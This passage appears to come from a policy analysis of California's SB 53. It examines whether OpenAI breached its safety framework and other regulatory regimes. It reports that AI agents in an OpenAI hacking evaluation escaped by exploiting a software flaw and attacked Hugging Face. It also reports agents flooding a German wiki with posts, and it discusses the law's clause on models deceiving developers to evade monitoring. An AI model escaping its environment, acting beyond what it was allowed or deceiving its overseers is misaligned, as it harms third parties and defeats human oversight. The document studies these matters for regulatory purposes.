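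OpenAI's sincerity might not settle the legal question. SB 53 has a good-faith exception for misleading statements but not for failing to comply with a framework, although the size of the fine depends on how severe the violation is. Courts must also interpret the law liberally in light of its purposes, which helps the Midas Project. A court would have to decide whether the note in the system card amounted to a material change to the framework. If it did, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework, and a note about the framework's intended meaning might not be enough.

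The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, so the public may never learn whether it examined the complaint. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought a breach would be all the more embarrassing because SB 53 only requires a company to follow a safety plan that it chooses and may change, and to be honest about it. The dispute shows why it matters who interprets a framework, because if a developer can decide after the fact what a clause meant, the law can enforce only the promises the developer still agrees it made.

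### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't trigger the law

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The California Legislature defined four kinds of incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
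- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out this behaviour.

A catastrophic risk here means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and is not known to have caused damage on that scale, so only the rule on deception could have applied.

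SB 53 excludes some evaluations from its rule on deception, but only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. The exclusion doesn't cover OpenAI's evaluation, which measured how well its models could hack, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. A better reason to think the rule didn't apply is that the agents got out by exploiting a software flaw, and SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" to include this. A prosecutor could still try to argue that it does.

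Reporting an incident to California wouldn't have made it public anyway, because incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, starting in 2027. The public learned far more from OpenAI's own announcement than it would have from a report to the state.

The duty to follow a framework doesn't depend on anyone being hurt, so it could apply where the reporting rule doesn't. In July, Calvin and Johnston told Fortune (2026) that a model involved in the attack seemed to have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this. If Calvin and Johnston were right, OpenAI may have broken its framework during events it had no duty to report. But under the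 framework OpenAI itself decides when a model has reached Critical, and SB 53 doesn't give that decision to anyone else.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that on 21 August, in the final days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked the state to close the gap by extending SB 53 to models in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack, but probably not the 17,000 posts that AI agents left on a German wiki, since posting on an open website doesn't expose confidential information.

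The company had fought California's first attempt at such a law in 2024 and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it. Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, had called for mandatory disclosure 18 days before OpenAI made its request.

### What state attorneys general did under other laws

The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August come from other states, so they couldn't use SB 53. In their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General, they relied on general consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they said OpenAI may have violated. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, demanded that no employee suffer for protected whistleblowing, and asked it to stop all internal tests of advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them safely.

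That last request has a serious drawback. Developers use such tests to find out whether a model has reached a dangerous level. OpenAI could have complied by testing less, but it would then have known less about the models it went on training.

General laws can apply to conduct that legislators didn't foresee when they wrote an AI law, and states are already using them. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, before the Hugging Face attack. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI launched ChatGPT using deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings. California sued over the attack in November and is asking for civil penalties and an injunction.

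These laws also have the drawback that a company's safest response may be to publish less. A company can read SB 53 to see which documents it must publish and when, but it is much harder to predict which sentence in a candid incident report will support a claim of deception.

### Whom an employee may tell

Much of the evidence that a company had broken its framework would be known only to its staff. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing an employee who tells the right person that the company has violated the law, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made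 a report monthly updates, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

These whistleblower rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed a disabled monitor would have to rely on the state's older, more general whistleblower law.

The list of people an employee may tell is also short. It includes the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors and colleagues with authority to investigate, but not journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The law therefore gives OpenAI staff little reassurance about speaking to assessors the company has invited in, which was the worry after it dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn. Adding approved evaluators to the list would be a small change.

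### Regulators, auditors and a voluntary accord

New York, Illinois and the European Union have rules that, as written, go further than California's. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, and sets up a state office to oversee developers. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable models, and they can sign its code of practice as one way to show that they comply.

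| | Who receives the information | Who checks it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The public gets frameworks and release reports. A state office gets incident reports and summaries of internal risks. | The attorney general, by suing | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | The public gets frameworks. The state gets incident reports. | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
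| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office gets frameworks, model reports and incident reports. The public gets summaries at most. | The AI Office, which can evaluate models itself | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House Accord | The company's outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor | None |

For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little experience of how it will use that power.

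Under the European system, a regulator also receives fuller reports than the public gets in California. Developers should be more willing to include sensitive details in reports the public doesn't see, much as confidentiality helps inspectors at nuclear plants. The public then has to trust the regulator, as it had to over OpenAI's report on the wiki incident.

Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditing in 2026. An audit law that lets developers choose and pay their own auditors would risk repeating the mistake that the Gujarat experiment corrected.

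The White House Accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in late September, also involves outside auditors. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It is closer to Responsible Care than to SB 53, although the companies' public statements about complying with it could still count against them under laws on deceptive practices.

The federal government decided in August not to publish its separate voluntary scheme for testing new models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that outsiders don't know which companies take part, who the evaluators are or what criteria they use. He asks whether a company that made a false safety claim could still be liable if the government had approved its model. Under SB 53, a secret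 approval would at least not change what the company had promised in public.

### When companies keep promises to regulate themselves

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, who studied plants that reported their own violations, also examined whether plants that had promised to police themselves improved their compliance afterwards, and how this depended on what regulators were doing at the time. Their 2010 paper, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, uses data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act.

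Plants were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. A manager who volunteers probably believes in the idea, while one under threat may sign mainly to make the threat go away. Plants with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can support ordinary enforcement but cannot replace it.

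This complicates their earlier finding that recent enforcement made plants more likely to report violations. Pressure seems to produce more promises, but companies are less likely to keep the ones they make under direct threat.

SB 53 threatens a fine but provides for almost no surveillance, the opposite of the mix that worked in these plants. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports developers send in, but nothing in the law lets it test a model, inspect a company's systems or order an audit. The study also suggests that a framework that a company wrote voluntarily in 2023 may govern its conduct better than one that another company was required to write in 2026.

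The comparison is limited because regulators didn't choose at random which plants to watch, so the plants under heavy surveillance may have differed in other ways. The regulators in the study also threatened particular plants, which is more direct than a general law with a modest fine. Close surveillance would also be harder at an AI developer than at a factory, because it requires people who can judge whether the company's tests are any good.

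### Two reports from November 2026

Two reports published within eight days of each other recommend more checking but differ on who should set the standard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which Scott Singer led for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, appeared on 10 November. It supports the basic design of SB 53, in which companies devise their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, and government bodies verify the companies' claims.

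The report recommends that California strengthen the network of organisations able to evaluate models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It also identifies choices the state still has to make, such as how detailed frameworks should be and which incident reports to look at first. Of these, the level of detail most affects the incentive to be vague. If California required measurable thresholds, Firm B could no longer commit only to "appropriate safeguards".

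Ziosi and her co-authors know the field well, and several have moved to organisations with an interest in the outcome. One now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives incident reports, while a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. Readers may want to know about them when the report recommends trusting companies to design their own practices, although they don't show bias.

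The United Kingdom has no law on the most capable models. Its AI Security Institute tests them with the developers' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary testing doesn't guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

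The committee lists ten gaps, including independent verification of safety claims, legal powers to get access to models, safety evidence before release, compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and the power to stop a release. It also wants definitions of acceptable harm, and argues that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. A developer would then no longer set the most important promise in its framework, so it couldn't reduce its legal risk by promising less.

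A British law would have less reach than a Californian one. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, outside British jurisdiction. It is collecting evidence on a global convention partly for this reason. It also hopes that AI assurance will become a British export, which gives the country a commercial reason to favour more assurance.

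### The case against heavier rules

Lawmakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective policies, but acting late leaves people exposed, according to the Carnegie report. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's first policy into law in 2023, developers might still be bound by the three-month testing schedule and the self-copying threshold that Anthropic has since abandoned. A regulator can revise its rules, but usually more slowly than a company can.

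Rules can also reassure people too much. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill in 2024, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". OpenAI and other large companies said the bill would damage the AI economy. Smaller developers would probably find compliance costs hardest to bear, which is why SB 53 imposes its main duties only on companies with high revenue.

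Londoño objects instead that officials may abuse their discretion. If the government can approve or block a model on criteria that outsiders cannot see, a company may win approval through political connections, and a good model may be blocked because its developer lacks them. He wants a process that outside researchers can examine, and warns that even a voluntary scheme can become as prescriptive as licensing.

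These objections are strongest against detailed technical rules and secret approvals. They are weaker against a duty to let a competent public body test models, read the unredacted reports and publish whether it agrees with the company. Such a duty wouldn't fix any threshold in law, and Anthropic could still have changed its testing schedule. The public body would need money and skilled staff, whom AI companies are also trying to hire, and a leak could do serious harm. But the duty would add the surveillance that Short and Toffel found useful, and it would have given someone other than OpenAI the evidence to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous enough to need the safeguards.
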